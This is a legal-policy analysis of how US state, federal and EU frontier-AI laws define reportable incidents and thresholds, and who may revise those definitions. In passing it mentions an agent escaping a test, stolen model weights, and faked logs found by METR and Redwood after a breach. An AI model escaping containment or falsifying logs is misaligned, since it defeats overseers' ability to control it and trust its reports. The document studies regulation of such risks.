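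An open list used only for reporting actual disasters could avoid both problems if it required the same number of victims or dollar amount of damage as the listed dangers. A court would then not have to decide whether a mass poisoning resembles a cyberattack. SB 1047's catch-all specified no such amount and required only "comparable severity".

Anti-avoidance clauses keep a precise threshold and prohibit deliberate attempts to get around it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law separately prohibits splitting a transaction to avoid the report. A similar clause could cover a laboratory that divides one training run between two affiliates. It should not cover a laboratory that trains a smaller model, because encouraging smaller models may be one of the law's aims. Requiring proof of intent to avoid the threshold protects the clause from a vagueness challenge.

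None of these would have fully resolved the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because the unclear wording was in OpenAI's own framework. Legislators could add a rule that if a promise in a framework has two reasonable readings, the more protective one binds the developer until it publishes a correction. OpenAI would then have had to clarify its framework before releasing the model or apply the safeguards. Companies might respond by promising less, so the rule would work best alongside a short list of commitments that every framework must contain.

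## Who may update a definition after enactment

Official guidance can explain what a "single incident" is, but it cannot lower a threshold from 50 victims to 10. The legislature has to pass another law to change a number in a statute, unless the original law gave someone else that power.

| Text | Who can act | What they can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | A state agency, every year | Compute thresholds | Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold |
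| SB 53, 2025 drafts | Attorney general | Which developers the law covers | Legislators removed the power before passage |
| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology, every year | Nothing directly | It can only recommend changes to three definitions |
| Amended RAISE Act | A new state office | Implementing rules and perhaps extra reports | No express power over definitions |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Compute threshold and criteria for designating models | Parliament or the Council can block a change |
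| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A federal under secretary | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Increases only |

### From regulations to recommendations in California

Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a new state agency would have updated the definition of "covered model" by regulation every year from 2027. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the agency could have changed both the compute threshold for newly trained models and the one at which a fine-tuned copy became a new covered model.

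For new models, the agency could have used this power mainly to narrow the definition, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million. By Jack Clark's estimate, that buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have added no models, while raising it to 3 × 10^26 would have exempted some. The fine-tuning threshold had no cost condition, so the agency could have changed it to cover either more models or fewer.

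According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general direct power over the law's scope. Legislators removed that power in September 2025, in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Had it remained, an attorney general might have reimposed the heavier duties a year later on a company with $300 million in revenue, which the new threshold had just exempted. The power was also objectionable in principle, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and a prosecutor should not be able to enlarge the class of possible defendants.

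By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

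These criteria favour the existing compute test. A test based on capability would do worse on at least one of them, because developers cannot apply it before training. Yet the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had advised lawmakers to keep the ability "to change the metrics altogether", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the department might recommend tests based on capability.

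The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. As of August 2026, the state's tracker of official reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed under that section. The recommendations that state agencies published in November came from Newsom's September order, not from that section's reporting process.

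The department stopped accepting comments on 1 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Later comments might not have helped much, because the department reviews only three definitions, and "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" are not among them. Its review can change which companies SB 53 covers but not which events they must report.

### What New York's office may do

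New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. In the text published by the State Senate, section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. Examples include information about the aftermath of a critical safety incident and the transmission of developers' frameworks to the office.

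Section 1429 does not mention the definitions. The office could probably interpret terms that the Act leaves undefined, for example by deciding that a broken arm is a "serious injury" or that one automated fraud campaign is a "single incident". It could not lower the Act's threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, because a rule implementing the Act cannot contradict it.

New York courts also stop agencies from using general powers to make major policy choices. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had itself weighed health against economic interests, and because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject.

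The office might be able to use its power over reporting to get around the definition of an incident. It could leave "critical safety incident" alone and require a separate notice whenever someone steals a model's weights or an agent escapes from a test, even if nobody is hurt. A developer's stronger objection would be that legislators chose to require an injury and that, under *Boreali*, an agency can't reverse their choice. A brief confidential notice would be easier to defend than a duplicate of the statutory incident report. The developer would also object that the office may only "consider" new requirements, but this argument is weak because there would be little point in considering requirements the office could never impose.

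The office also decides what information large frontier developers must include in their disclosure statements. It could require them to list the models they have distilled from each flagship model, so the state would learn about student models below the compute threshold. A developer might object that the Act applies only to frontier models.

*§ 1422. Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the office to publish an annual report from 2028 with "recommended updates to this article, if any". This is broader than California's review because it can cover every definition in the Act, but it starts a year later and the office may recommend nothing.

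### The European Commission's power

The European Commission can itself raise or lower the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs it to do so by "delegated act", a regulation made under powers in the main law, when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. The Commission can also revise the criteria for designating individual models, which currently include energy consumption and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

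The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Elected politicians therefore keep a veto without having to pass a new law for every adjustment. EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential" parts of a law, and the Commission cannot use them to change the definition of a serious incident.

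### The same wording in three states

Because New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost unchanged, a developer can assess each model against one definition of catastrophic risk and use largely the same framework in all three states. Reporting deadlines differ, but a company that files within 72 hours everywhere will usually meet all of them.

Matching definitions save developers work, but the saving is easy to exaggerate. If New York had kept its threshold of 100 victims, a developer could have satisfied both states by designing its tests for California's lower threshold. Different wording creates more work when the definitions only partly overlap, as when one state counts supervised cyberattacks and another counts manslaughter by an unsupervised model.

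Copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of three legislatures has a one in three chance of failing to require reports of stolen weights. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 27 if they draft independently, but 1 in 3 if two copy the first. In this case, all three states enacted laws without the requirement, and each legislature must now act to add it.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would work best if at least one state collected reports that the others did not, so one state with a broader definition could help the others.

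California and New York have also prepared for a federal reporting rule. New York's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer may then choose to comply with New York's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard and sending the office copies of its reports. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates New York law. California's Office of Emergency Services has a similar power.

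A federal rule could therefore bring New York a broader definition of an incident without a vote by the state legislature. But the choice is the developer's, and it has little reason to choose the broader duty unless federal law already imposes it. Equivalence may also be hard to judge, since a federal rule might cover far more incidents than New York's but allow more time to report them, such as 15 days.

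### Definitions in the federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft with that combination, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors.

| Question | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
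|---|---|---|---|
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which help with weapons counts? | "Expert-level" help with CBRN weapons | Help with CBRN weapons that is "not publicly available" | The same, plus cyber weapons |
| Must developers report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who is a large developer? | Revenue above $500 million in a year | The same | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

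The June draft would have counted the losses of all 40,000 fraud victims together. The FRONTIER Act restores the single-incident limit but closes another gap. If hackers used a model's help to build a cyber weapon and supervised every step, their attack could still count, as long as that help was not publicly available. The bill does not define "cyber weapon".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also brings back a form of distillation clause. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also apply to any model developed later and trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This wording avoids the disputes over supervised learning, size and similar capabilities in New York's original definition. The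 remaining dispute would be over "substantial". The secretary would have to name any student model that already existed for the order to cover it.

The power to update thresholds is less well designed. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls them adjustable. The bill nevertheless directs that official to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances would call for a lower threshold if 3 × 10^25 operations in 2028 could produce a model as dangerous as one that took 10^26 in 2026. The cross-references also need correcting, because they cite definitions by letter in a section that numbers them.

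### Barring state laws

Federal law can displace (preempt) state law. The June draft would have barred state laws that specifically target AI model development, but only for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting) but has no end date.

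Supporters say uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Any gaps in a federal definition would also apply in every state. The bill would bar states from requiring reports of incidents involving any "AI model", but its federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. A state apparently could not require the maker of a small distilled model to report the theft of its weights, even though federal law would not require it either. California's AB 1 would also conflict with this bar.

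The bill's effect on state laws already in force is unclear. Under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of laws they mean to displace, though a court might give the summary little weight if the bill's text suggests otherwise. The bill would not displace generally applicable laws, so California could probably continue its unfair-competition suit against OpenAI.

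Neither proposal is close to settling who may update the definitions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and new language in it on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will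 lapse.

### Speed and control

The response to the Hugging Face breach roughly shows how slowly legislatures act. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, but its sponsors had already drafted most of it. California's direct response, AB 1, came on 7 December, 139 days after the disclosure. On the usual calendar, the governor would sign it in autumn 2027 and it would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after the disclosure. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

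An agency with the power to update the definition of an incident could have acted much sooner. New York agencies normally give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and they can adopt a temporary emergency rule immediately. A rule proposed in August could have taken effect before the end of the year.

However, a rule written in the last week of July would have rested on very little evidence, because METR and Redwood did not publish their findings about the faked logs until late August. OpenAI's own proposal that month, which concentrated on attacks on third parties, shows how closely a quick fix can follow the latest incident. Legislative hearings are slow partly because they let opponents and outside experts point out such problems. They also let voters hold someone responsible for a bad definition.

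How freely an agency should be able to update a definition depends on what the definition triggers. A threshold that decides which models are covered affects training runs that companies plan months ahead, so the FRONTIER Act's 180 days of notice for threshold changes is sensible. Legislators should also set the range within which an agency can move the threshold. A duty to send the state a few paragraphs about an escaped agent can change with much less notice. Legislators could let an agency expand that duty immediately, with the expansion lapsing after a year unless they voted to keep it.
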